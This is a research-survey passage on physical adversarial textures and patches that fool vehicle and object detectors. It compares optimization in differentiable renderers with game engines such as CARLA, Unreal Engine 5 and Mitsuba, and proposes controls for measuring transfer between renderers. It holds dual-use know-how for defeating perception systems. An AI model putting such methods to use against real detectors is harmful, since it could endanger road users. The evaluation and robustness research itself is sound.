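Suppose a texel appears in one sunlit view, where the detector's gradient with respect to the pixel is 0.2, and one shaded view, where it is −0.3. The stand-in gives both views a weight of 0.9, so the weighted gradients sum to −0.09. With the engine's true weights of about 0.83 and 0.17, they sum to +0.11. The straight-through step would therefore brighten a texel that it should darken.

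The stand-in must also draw each texel in the right place. If its image is shifted by one pixel and the pattern has stripes one pixel wide, the gradient for each stripe goes to the stripe next to it. Alignment therefore matters more than realism, at least for the direction of the step.

### Patches in CARLA with and without its images

Xu and colleagues tested the method on flat rectangular screens in 20 CARLA scenes. The detector was a Faster R-CNN trained to find vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA's images. The patch, which didn't cover these objects, was meant to make the detector draw false boxes and miss real objects elsewhere in the picture.

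Their stand-in was a simple PyTorch function that stretches a flat image in perspective to fit the screen's outline. It has no lights or materials, which CARLA supplied in the forward image.

For most of the patches, Xu and colleagues started from a picture of city art and limited how far each color value could change. They also optimized two patches without a limit, using the same optimizer, step size and 500 steps for both. For one of these they used CARLA's images, and for the other they did not. They then rendered all the patches in CARLA:

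| Patch | CARLA's images used for optimization | AP50 | False boxes on the background | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City art, unaltered | | 43.29% | 15 | 306 |
| Changes up to 2/255 | Yes | 33.20% | 44 | 342 |
| Changes up to 4/255 | Yes | 17.12% | 86 | 391 |
| Changes up to 8/255 | Yes | 4.22% | 110 | 436 |
| No limit | No | 38.73% | 16 | 314 |
| No limit | Yes | 0.00% | 157 | 476 |

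(AP50 is average precision at an overlap of at least half.)

The unlimited patch lowered average precision by 43 points when it was optimized on CARLA's images, but by less than 5 when it was optimized without them. Most studies in this field lack this comparison. Even changes of at most 2/255, which are hard to see, lowered average precision more than the unlimited patch optimized outside the simulator.

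The weak patch is also a partial control for strange appearance. It could take any colors but hardly disturbed the detector, so a conspicuous pattern on the screen doesn't explain the other patch's success. A random patch would still have been a useful additional control.

A retained share can't be calculated for this experiment because Xu and colleagues report no score for the weak patch on the pasted images used to make it. If the patch did poorly on those images too, the optimization would be part of the problem. The gap may also come from several effects at once, since the engine changes the patch's brightness and sharpness, and trees or vehicles in the scene can cover parts of it.

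The scenes also favor the attacker, because Xu and colleagues seem to have scored each patch in the same view they optimized it for. They leave the combination with EOT for future work. The result shows that the engine's images can make an attack far stronger for a known scene, but not whether the patch would work from a different angle or in the rain.

In another experiment, they replaced the engine with a printer and a phone camera. They printed altered versions of six photographs, photographed the prints, and ran a classifier on the results. In the backward pass, they treated the photo of the print as identical to the digital image. The classifier got five of the six unaltered photographs right, both on screen and in print.

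With changes limited to 4/255, each attack worked best on the kind of image used to optimize it. Ordinary PGD left no correct labels on the digital images and three on the printed ones, while the version that used pictures of the prints left three on the digital images and none on the prints. Six photographs are a tiny sample. The experiment took 113 printouts, which shows why this method is more practical in a simulator.

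### Unreal Engine 5 paired with Mitsuba

A perspective function can't wrap a texture around a car. For objects with depth, Xu and colleagues suggest a mesh renderer such as PyTorch3D. Phute and colleagues built such a system in *UNDREAM*, with Mitsuba standing in for Unreal Engine 5.

They first copy the scene's geometry from Unreal to Mitsuba. A script reads the positions and rotations of the camera and the object from Unreal's timeline and writes one Mitsuba scene file for each frame. The two programs use different axes. In Unreal the third coordinate points up, and in Mitsuba the second does, so the script swaps them:

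$$\begin{pmatrix}x'\\y'\\z'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\\z\end{pmatrix}.$$

A camera at (3, 1, 2) in Unreal therefore moves to (3, 2, 1) in Mitsuba. Swapping the last two coordinates also converts Unreal's left-handed axes to Mitsuba's right-handed ones. Rotations need more care because when Unreal's pitch is exactly 90 degrees up or down, yaw and roll turn the object about the same axis, and a simple conversion can lose one of these rotations.

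The units may cause errors. *UNDREAM* lists meters for Unreal and centimeters for Mitsuba, while the supplement to *ALLUDE*, by the same research group, equates one Unreal unit with about one centimeter. Scaling the object and all distances by the same factor leaves the picture unchanged, but if the script scales only the distances, the object comes out 100 times too large or too small. Phute and colleagues suggest rendering the object in plain white and comparing its place in the picture, which would reveal this error.

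The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Unreal renders the sequence with the current texture on the object.
2. The detector runs on Unreal's images, and the software computes the loss and its gradient for each pixel.
3. Mitsuba carries these gradients back from the pixels to the texels.
4. An attack such as PGD updates the texture.
5. The software loads the new texture into Unreal for the next round.

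This is the straight-through estimator with Mitsuba as $R$. The conversion that Phute and colleagues describe copies the camera and objects but not Unreal's lights or weather. In this design, the omission affects only the gradient, because the detector runs on Unreal's own images, which include fog and shadows. Mitsuba's more realistic light simulation should matter less here than in an attack that computes its loss on Mitsuba's images.

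They measured classification accuracy and detection mAP under four limits on the color change. Both values were 100% with the normal texture:

| Limit, out of 255 levels | PGD, accuracy | PGD, mAP | Auto-PGD, accuracy | Auto-PGD, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33.0% | 45.3% | 33.0% | 40.2% |
| 100 | 31.6% | 45.0% | 28.3% | 32.8% |
| 200 | 23.8% | 29.5% | 20.0% | 19.8% |
| 255 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 9.5% | 15.8% |

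(Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The paper's text gives 6.9% as the lowest mAP, but the lowest value in its table is 14.3%.)

The attack clearly works on Unreal's images, but the table doesn't show how much those images helped, because it has no row for textures optimized only in Mitsuba and then loaded into Unreal. Adding that baseline would only require computing the loss in step 2 on Mitsuba's images. The gain from using Unreal's images might be as large as the gap Xu and colleagues found with flat patches, or it could be smaller, since Mitsuba is a much better renderer than a perspective function.

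The table also has no result for a random texture. The detector was DETR, which was unusually sensitive to random paint in the CARLA and Unreal tests described in earlier sections. At the highest limit the attacker can replace every color, so some of the drop from 100% to 14.3% may not be due to the optimization.

Phute and colleagues also show a sphere that the optimizer changed mainly on the side facing the camera. Attacks optimized on Unreal's images therefore still need many viewpoints.

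### ALLUDE's loss seems to use Mitsuba's images

*ALLUDE*, whose Unreal results appear in the previous section, also pairs Unreal with Mitsuba. Its supplement, however, describes computing the detector's loss on frames rendered in Mitsuba, the stand-in, so the straight-through estimator isn't involved.

The software's division into two processes fits this reading. The first runs Unreal, captures the scene and loads the updated texture. The second, which the first restarts for every iteration, runs Mitsuba and computes the detector's gradient. Their description doesn't include a step that passes Unreal's pixels to the loss. The published code could differ from the supplement, and inspecting the images that enter the detector would settle the question.

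If the loss used Unreal's images, the 100 sampled attacks show what an attacker can achieve by optimizing on the engine itself. If it used Mitsuba's, they are another test of whether textures made in one renderer work in another. Success in 40 of 86 usable configurations would then be fairly good evidence of transfer, though the random starting noise may also have contributed.

This matters most for the weather result. Mitsuba doesn't support complex weather, so if the optimizer used only Mitsuba's images, the attack may never have adapted a texture "optimized in fog" to fog. The similar success rates across weather conditions would then suggest that the textures still work when the weather changes, rather than that an attacker can find a suitable texture for each condition.

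It could also help explain why AutoAttack did little better than the much shorter FGSM attack. AutoAttack keeps the texture with the highest loss found so far. If it computes that loss from Mitsuba's images, the extra steps may improve details that affect the loss only in Mitsuba. Scoring every intermediate texture in both programs would show whether the two scores diverge.

Both systems at least load the updated texture into Unreal during the attack. *UNDREAM* benefits more from this, because any damage from saving and loading the texture appears in its next set of images and affects the loss.

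*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020) shows what can happen without that feedback. It presents attacks on agents that move through virtual rooms to answer questions. The attackers altered the scene in a differentiable renderer, saved it as mesh, material and JPG files, and loaded these into the agents' usual renderer, which provides no gradients. The attacks still worked there but were weaker. The paper lists the conversion to files and poor transfer of the optimized pattern itself among the likely causes.

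The robot attack Tex3D matches the object's pose, the camera and the lights between its two programs at every step. An accurate pose is especially important because the robot's movements change what it sees next. The two programs can still produce different pixels when the poses match, so it's worth checking which program's images enter the robot's model when the attack computes its loss.

### Random light and material instead of an engine

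An attacker can also use only the differentiable renderer and vary its settings widely, in the hope that a texture that works under many artificial conditions will also work under the engine's. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* presents one such attack, FPA, which varies the light and the car's material.

This is EOT with a wider range of conditions. It avoids running an engine at every step and doesn't tie the texture to one program's lighting. The printed photographs of Xu and colleagues suggest that the straight-through method does risk tying the texture to the conditions it was optimized in, since the versions optimized on prints were less effective on screen.

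But the attacker can vary only what the renderer can draw, and random brightness and gloss don't produce cast shadows. The attacker would have to add shadows separately, for example as random dark shapes over the rendered car, and think of every other important effect too. An engine's image already contains the effects the engine simulates, whether or not the attacker has thought of them.

A wider range of conditions also makes the optimization harder. Xiao and colleagues' shape attacks succeeded less often as the range of camera angles grew. Widening the range of lighting and materials may have the same effect, so a very broad range could produce a texture that works only moderately well under any given condition.

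Zhou and colleagues' weather experiment offers only indirect evidence, because with the Neural Mesh Renderer alone, the weather changed the background but not the light on the car. FPA changes the car itself, so it might do better.

A fair comparison would use one car, one detector and three textures. The attacker would optimize the first texture in the differentiable renderer with fixed settings, the second in the same renderer with random lighting and materials, and the third on the engine's images with gradients from the differentiable renderer, using the same computing time for each. Testing all three in that engine and then in a different one would show whether the advantage of using an engine's images extends beyond that engine.

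## Why scores from the optimization renderer tend to be too high

Most of the objects in the preceding experiments were less effective in a second renderer, but a few were equally effective and one was slightly more effective. A short calculation shows why effectiveness usually drops and when it can rise.

### Splitting the drop into three parts

Let $A_o(T)$ be the effect of texture $T$ in the optimization renderer and $A_e(T)$ its effect in the evaluation renderer. Both use the same measure, such as the drop in detection rate compared with the normal texture, and a higher value means a stronger attack. Let $T_o$ be the texture that maximizes $A_o$ and $T_e$ the texture that maximizes $A_e$. An attacker who uses only the optimization renderer can search for $T_o$ but not for $T_e$.

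The drop on re-rendering is $A_o(T_o)-A_e(T_o)$. If we add and subtract the two effects of $T_e$, we get

$$A_o(T_o)-A_e(T_o)=\underbrace{[A_o(T_o)-A_o(T_e)]}_{\text{home advantage}}+\underbrace{[A_o(T_e)-A_e(T_e)]}_{\text{renderer gap}}+\underbrace{[A_e(T_e)-A_e(T_o)]}_{\text{missed effect}}.$$

The home advantage can't be negative, because no texture scores higher than $T_o$ in the optimization renderer. Nor can the missed effect, because no texture scores higher than $T_e$ in the evaluation renderer. The renderer gap compares the same texture in two renderers and can have either sign. Re-rendering therefore raises the attack's score only if the renderer gap is negative and larger in magnitude than the sum of the other two parts.

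Here are two invented cases, with effects in percentage points:

| | Case with a drop | Case with a rise |
|---|---|---|
| $T_o$ in the optimization renderer | 80 | 50 |
| $T_e$ in the optimization renderer | 55 | 45 |
| $T_e$ in the evaluation renderer | 60 | 75 |
| $T_o$ in the evaluation renderer | 35 | 65 |
| Home advantage | 25 | 5 |
| Renderer gap | −5 | −30 |
| Missed effect | 25 | 10 |
| Drop | 45 | −15 |

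In the case with a drop, the evaluation renderer is no harder to attack than the optimization renderer. The texture that works best in the evaluation renderer has an effect of 60 there and only 55 in the optimization renderer. The attack loses 45 points because the attacker optimized it on images from the optimization renderer. In the case with a rise, the evaluation renderer might show a dim street where the detector barely finds the normal car. Almost any well-placed pattern then hides the car, including one made in the optimization renderer.

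We can also run the experiment in reverse, making the texture for the evaluation renderer and testing it in the optimization renderer. The drop is then $A_e(T_e)-A_o(T_e)$, the renderer gap with the opposite sign. Adding the two drops cancels the renderer gap and leaves the home advantage plus the missed effect, a sum that is never negative. In the case where the score rises, the attack gains 15 points in one direction and loses 30 in the other.

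Xu and colleagues' test with printed photographs is close to a full measurement, with a printer and a phone camera instead of a second renderer. Each attack removed all five correct labels on the kind of image used to optimize it, but only two on the other kind. The home advantage and the missed effect are therefore 3 photographs each, the renderer gap is −3, and the drop is 3. The sample is tiny, but all four numbers come from one experiment, which is rare.

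Real attackers don't find the best possible texture, so the guarantee holds only approximately. If the optimizer stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, as it did in the Unity experiment, a texture optimized for longer in the engine might score higher even in the optimization renderer, which would make the home advantage negative.

The missed effect is easier to estimate, because any texture that outperforms the attacker's in the evaluation renderer gives a minimum for it. In CARLA, the flat patch optimized on the simulator's images lowered average precision by 38.7 points more than the patch optimized without them. In the weather experiment of Zhou and colleagues, the learned network improved the texture's effect by 0.34 when the attacker used 16 weathers. The missed effect could be larger in both cases, since a better texture may exist.

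### Choosing the highest of many imperfect scores

The optimization renderer can overstate the chosen texture's effect by a large amount even if it is accurate on average. Suppose three textures would each have an effect of 50 in the photorealistic engine. The optimization renderer's errors raise or lower each score by 10, independently and with equal chance, and the attacker picks the texture with the highest score. At least one score is raised with probability 7/8, so the highest score averages 57.5, although the chosen texture still has an effect of 50 in the engine. With ten textures, the highest score averages almost 60, and real attackers choose among far more than ten.

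Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains that a decision looks better than it is when judged by its average score on the data used to choose it, and relates this to overfitting in machine learning.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, work out the same problem for robots that learn in a physics simulator. A robot's control program has parameters $\theta$, and the simulator has physical settings $\xi$, such as masses and friction. The program's performance is $J(\theta,\xi)$, and $\hat J_n(\theta)$ is its average over $n$ randomly drawn simulators. They define the simulation optimization bias as

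$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big]-\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

The inequality holds because choosing a new $\theta$ for each set of simulators can do at least as well on average as choosing one $\theta$ for all of them. For textures, this bias corresponds to the sum of the home advantage and the renderer gap, $A_o(T_o)-A_e(T_e)$. Muratore and colleagues call the counterpart of the missed effect the optimality gap.

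Their proof requires the simulators' errors to average out. They meet this condition by treating the training simulators and the target as draws from the same distribution. Renderers don't satisfy it. PyTorch3D's standard shaders, for example, leave out cast shadows in every scene, so this error doesn't average out.

The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the score will drop in the engine for any particular pair of renderers. The score can rise if the optimization renderer omits something and the omission makes attacks look weaker. In the earlier two-texel example, plain sunlight gave the pattern more contrast in the engine, while shadow and glare removed most of its contrast. A scene's lighting may therefore help determine whether the score rises or falls.

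### A high score can favor the wrong method

A comparison in TT3D shows how misleading a score on the optimization target can be, although the target here is a classifier rather than a renderer. Huang and colleagues made adversarial objects against ResNet-101 in four ways, rendered all the images with nvdiffrast, and scored the objects on ResNet-101 and ten other classifiers.

| What the attack optimizes for color | ASR on ResNet-101 | Average ASR on ten other classifiers | Ratio |
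|---|---|---|---|
| Each vertex color directly | 99.9% | 3.3% | 0.03 |
| Weights of a small network | 56.9% | 33.0% | 0.58 |
| Grid of stored features | 80.9% | 52.9% | 0.65 |
| Grid and network together | 89.0% | 65.4% | 0.73 |

A researcher who looked only at ResNet-101 results would choose direct optimization, which does by far the worst on the other classifiers. Limiting the search doesn't necessarily help, since the version of TT3D that changes only the network does worse than the full version on every classifier.

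Overfitting can also affect which parts of the object the attack relies on. According to *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), ordinary optimization tends to concentrate a camouflage's effect in small areas, such as the front and rear of a vehicle. The paper's method repeatedly hides parts of the pattern during optimization, so the attack has to use the rest of the surface. Its stated aim is robustness to rotation, but it may also help when the renderer changes, because an attack that depends entirely on the hood can fail if the photorealistic engine renders glare there.

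### The retained shares side by side

Some studies use the same renderer for optimization and testing, so their results can't show how much that choice raises the scores. In *Transferable 3D Adversarial Textures using End-to-end Optimization*, Pestana, Akhtar and colleagues (2022) used PyTorch3D both to make six textures for a 3D tank and to render the tank in the test images. They optimized each texture against six classifiers at once to produce a label such as "banana" or "ostrich", then tested it on 18 classifiers, with 8 views in front of 21 backgrounds. On average, the classifiers recognized the normal tank in 73.4% of images and the repainted tank in 0.1% to 8.7%, depending on the texture.

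They checked whether any conspicuous picture would work by wrapping an ordinary photograph of a banana around the tank. Most classifiers still classified it as a tank. This is evidence that strange paint alone does not cause misclassification, although a photograph of a banana is not a random texture.

Pestana and colleagues report that adding backgrounds during optimization lowered average accuracy from 13.0% to 1.9%, but the real drop is probably from about 3% to 2%. The six earlier textures, optimized against a plain background, average only 3.1% in the paper's main results. Adding the normal tank as a seventh texture raises the average to 13.1%, so the 13.0% almost certainly includes it. The reported drop therefore makes the earlier textures look more overfitted to the plain background than they probably were.

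The table below collects the retained shares from the earlier sections. An asterisk marks a share that isn't comparable with the others because the goal, the metric or the detector changed.

| Experiment | Measure | Retained share | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| TT3D, nvdiffrast to Blender, classifier used for optimization | Targeted ASR | 0.92–0.94 | Possibly different objects |
| TT3D, nvdiffrast to Blender, ten other classifiers | Targeted ASR | 0.69–0.73 | Possibly different objects |
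| TT3D, nvdiffrast to MeshLab, classifier used for optimization | Targeted ASR | 0.68–0.77 | Cameras and lights not reported |
| TT3D, nvdiffrast to MeshLab, ten other classifiers | Targeted ASR | 0.74–0.77 | Cameras and lights not reported |
| Household objects, PyTorch3D to Unity, MobileNetV2 | Accuracy drop | 0.64 | No random texture |
| Household objects, PyTorch3D to Unity, Inception-v3 | Accuracy drop | 0.41, or 0.27 on the eight shared objects | No random texture |
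| MeshAdv, Neural Mesh Renderer to Mitsuba | Any wrong label | About 0.6* | Goal changed from targeted to untargeted |
| DAS and FCA, composites to CARLA, Faster R-CNN | P@0.5, then average precision | 0.20–0.30* | Metric, views and version of the detector changed |
| CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA in Unreal Engine 5 | mAP@50 | None | Detector changed, no score in the original renderers |
| Tank textures of Pestana and colleagues | Accuracy drop | None | No second renderer |

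The shares without an asterisk range from 0.27 to 0.94, which is too wide for a rule of thumb. They also can't be used to rank the evaluation renderers, because the objects, attacks and measures differ.

The one score that rose in TT3D, for EfficientNet-B0 in MeshLab, doesn't contradict the calculation. Huang and colleagues had optimized those objects against DenseNet-121, so the objects weren't the best possible ones against EfficientNet-B0 even in nvdiffrast, and the home advantage could be negative. The fall in all 39 other scores on classifiers not used for optimization is more surprising. The objects' effect apparently depended on features of nvdiffrast's images that affect many classifiers.

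In MeshAdv, Xiao and colleagues also made adversarial textures, which had targeted success rates of 99.8% against DenseNet and 100% against Inception-v3 in the Neural Mesh Renderer. However, they re-rendered only the altered shapes in Mitsuba. Re-rendering the textures too would have allowed a cleaner comparison between texture and shape.

### Controls that would isolate the renderer

An experimenter who wants to attribute a drop to the renderer needs the following:

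1. **The normal texture in both renderers.** The home advantage and the missed effect each compare two textures in one renderer, so the normal texture's score cancels. It doesn't cancel in the renderer gap. Without it, a renderer that makes every car harder to detect can look like one that strengthens attacks.
2. **Random textures in both renderers.** They should have the same limit on color change as the attack and go through the same file conversion. Several are better than one, since a single random texture may be unusually strong or weak.
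3. **The same detector, goal and metric.** A change from targeted to untargeted success can hide most of a drop.
4. **The same mesh, UV map and material.** Phute and colleagues note that Unreal doesn't apply textures to all objects in the same way, so the same limit on color change can produce different visible changes. A test pattern can reveal a wrong UV map, but the experimenter also has to match gloss and brightness.
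5. **The same cameras and lights, including views not used for optimization.** The new views separate overfitting to the renderer from overfitting to particular pictures.
6. **A texture optimized for the evaluation renderer, scored in both renderers.** This supplies an estimate of $T_e$, without which nobody can separate the three parts of the drop.

No experiment described so far has all six:

| Experiment | Adversarial object scored in | Normal texture scored in | Random texture scored in | Same detector | Same mesh and mapping | Same cameras | Texture made for the evaluation renderer |
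|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeshAdv in Mitsuba | Both | Optimization renderer | Neither | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| TT3D in MeshLab and Blender | Both | Not reported | Neither | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Household objects in Unity | Both | Both | Neither | Yes | Converted | Yes | No |
| DAS and FCA in CARLA | Both, in separate papers | CARLA, unclear for composites | CARLA | Different version | Converted | No | Approximately, RAUCA |
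| Four textures by Zhou and colleagues in CARLA | CARLA | CARLA | CARLA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approximately, with a learned network |
| Published textures in Unreal Engine 5 | Unreal | Unreal | Unreal | No | Converted | No | Unclear |
| Flat patches in CARLA | CARLA | CARLA | Neither | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Yes |

The flat-patch experiment would be the easiest to complete. Xu and colleagues already have a patch made without CARLA's images, a patch made with them, and CARLA scores for both. To get all four numbers in the calculation, they would only need to score both patches and the unaltered picture on the pasted images from the perspective function, with no further optimization.

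The Unity experiment by Meloni and colleagues has the best baselines, but it doesn't test the reverse direction, from Unity to PyTorch3D. Researchers could make a second set of textures using Unity's images and the straight-through estimator, then score both sets in both programs. PyTorch3D already has the objects and cameras.

Other studies standardize part of the procedure for a different purpose, which is to help show which attack is strongest under common conditions. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* ports several older attack methods in a uniform way, so that differences between renderers don't distort the comparison. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) compares its texture in CARLA with five others, including FCA and RAUCA. It photographs the car at eight elevations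 from 0 to 60 degrees and every 2 degrees around it, for a total of 1,440 combinations of angles. To learn how much a renderer matters, an experimenter has to keep the attack fixed and change the renderer.

Pasted patches need an additional check. In one common procedure, the simulator draws a plain colored rectangle, and the researcher later finds its corners and pastes the patch over it. Phute and colleagues point out that an error of a few pixels can change the patch's appearance from frame to frame, and argue that this makes attacks look too strong. They don't measure the effect, though, and misalignment could also weaken the patch. Having the engine draw the patch on the rectangle and comparing the two versions' scores would show whether pasting makes attacks look stronger or weaker.

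### Optimizing over several renderers

If the optimizer exploits the errors of one renderer, an obvious remedy is to use several. With renderers $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the attacker would look for

$$T^{*}=\arg\max_T\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_{r_i}(T).$$

In the example with three textures, suppose the attacker scores each texture in two renderers with independent errors and averages the results. Each average is then too high by 10 with probability 1/4, correct with probability 1/2 and too low by 10 with probability 1/4. The winning score averages 55.6, compared with 57.5 for one renderer and a true effect of 50. Muratore and colleagues prove more generally that the average inflation never grows as the number of independently drawn simulators increases.

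Nobody seems to have published an attack that averages over several renderers in this way. Pestana and colleagues apply the same idea to classifiers, averaging the loss over six of them. EOT averages over cameras and lights, but within one renderer.

The choice of renderers would matter more than their number. The Neural Mesh Renderer, Soft Rasterizer and PyTorch3D all lack cast shadows and tone mapping in their standard form. A texture that works in all three may still depend on uniform lighting, because averaging over renderers doesn't remove an error they all share. Mitsuba with full light simulation, nvdiffrast with random gloss and tone curves, and a network trained on an engine's images would make a more useful set. The attacker could also maximize the lowest of the $n$ effects instead of the average, so that a strong result in one renderer can't offset a failure in another.

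The closest tested example comes from robotics. Muratore and colleagues trained controllers for a ball balancer and for a cart that balances a pole, using only simulators with random physical settings, and the controllers worked on the real devices without further training. During training, the method estimates how much another controller could outperform the current one on a given set of simulators, and it stops when this gap is small. An attacker could similarly optimize a fresh texture for a new set of renderers and check how much it outperforms the current texture there.

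However, *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) notes that a more accurate simulator can produce a better controller than random settings do, because the learner can concentrate on one environment. The paper's method still trains on random simulators, but it measures the controller on the real system after each round and uses the result to choose a better range of settings for the next.

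A version for textures could fit the range of lights and gloss in the same way, using only detection scores from the game engine. It would need no gradients from the engine and would search over perhaps ten settings rather than millions of texels. The paper also warns that a controller that barely moves the system may reveal too little about the system's settings. Similarly, a texture attack too weak to change any score in the engine would give the search no information about the lights and gloss.

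A fair test would leave out one renderer at a time. The attacker would optimize a texture on all the others, score it in the one left out, and compare the result with that of a texture optimized for the same computing time in a single renderer.

### Is the engine's score any truer?

A game engine also only approximates reality, so a lower score there isn't necessarily closer to the truth. It leaves out some optical effects, and the score can also depend on the engine's tone curve or on the brightness encoding it uses when it saves an image.

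The optimizer chooses a texture for its high score in the optimization renderer, even if part of that score comes from the renderer's errors. This selection tends to inflate the score. The photorealistic engine's score may also be too high or too low, but it doesn't have this inflation because the engine's errors played no part in the choice. A test set in machine learning is useful for the same reason, even if some of its labels are wrong. Once the attacker optimizes on the engine's images, the engine loses this advantage, and a fair test needs a third renderer.

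Photographs of a finished object can help to show which renderer predicts reality better. TT3D is one of the few cases with all the necessary numbers. These are the ASRs on the classifier used for optimization, with the average over three backgrounds for the filmed 3D prints:

| Images | ResNet-101 objects | DenseNet-121 objects |
|---|---|---|
| nvdiffrast | 89.0% | 96.7% |
| Blender | 83.9% | 88.8% |
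| MeshLab | 60.7% | 74.7% |
| Filmed prints | 83.1% | 82.4% |

The optimization renderer overestimates success on the prints by 6 and 14 points, while MeshLab underestimates it by 22 and 8. Blender comes closest in both columns. There were few prints and the camera angles differed, but the MeshLab results support the objection that a second renderer can be further from reality than the first.

FCA also had a stronger effect on toy cars than in CARLA, although the camera was much closer to the toy cars. A drop on re-rendering is therefore good evidence that an attack depends on the renderer, but it doesn't estimate how often the attack would work on a street.

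### Weak attacks and robust detectors

The other objection is that a detector may look robust only because the attack was made for a different renderer. The calculation fully supports this objection. Testing $T_o$ in the engine measures $A_e(T_o)$, but the detector's real weakness there is at least $A_e(T_e)$. The difference, the missed effect, can be as large as the whole scale.

For example, in the clear-noon test in Unreal Engine 5, DETR looked robust against FCA from the elevated camera, but it never detected the car with the texture that Phute and colleagues had optimized against DETR.

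The problem grows as researchers reuse old textures on new kinds of detectors. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) attacks BEVFormer, a model that combines several cameras into a map of the road seen from above. The paper compares its own texture, optimized against BEVFormer, with unadapted textures from FCA, DTA, ACTIVE, RAUCA and CNCA. This is a reasonable test of whether older camouflage still works. But if the older textures fail, that would be weak evidence of BEVFormer's robustness, because they were optimized against ordinary 2D detectors.

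The same caution applies to defenses. Meloni and colleagues suggest using adversarial objects in virtual environments to train or test more robust classifiers. Textures optimized with PyTorch3D lose much of their strength in Unity, so a classifier that resists them there has passed a weaker test. A developer should also attack it with textures optimized on Unity's images.

Even a direct attack gives only a lower limit on a detector's weakness, since a better optimizer might find a stronger texture. Phute and colleagues' fire hydrants stayed above the success threshold in all ten attacks made specifically for them. That is better evidence of robustness than the failure of a texture made for something else, but the longest of those attacks computed only 80 gradients.
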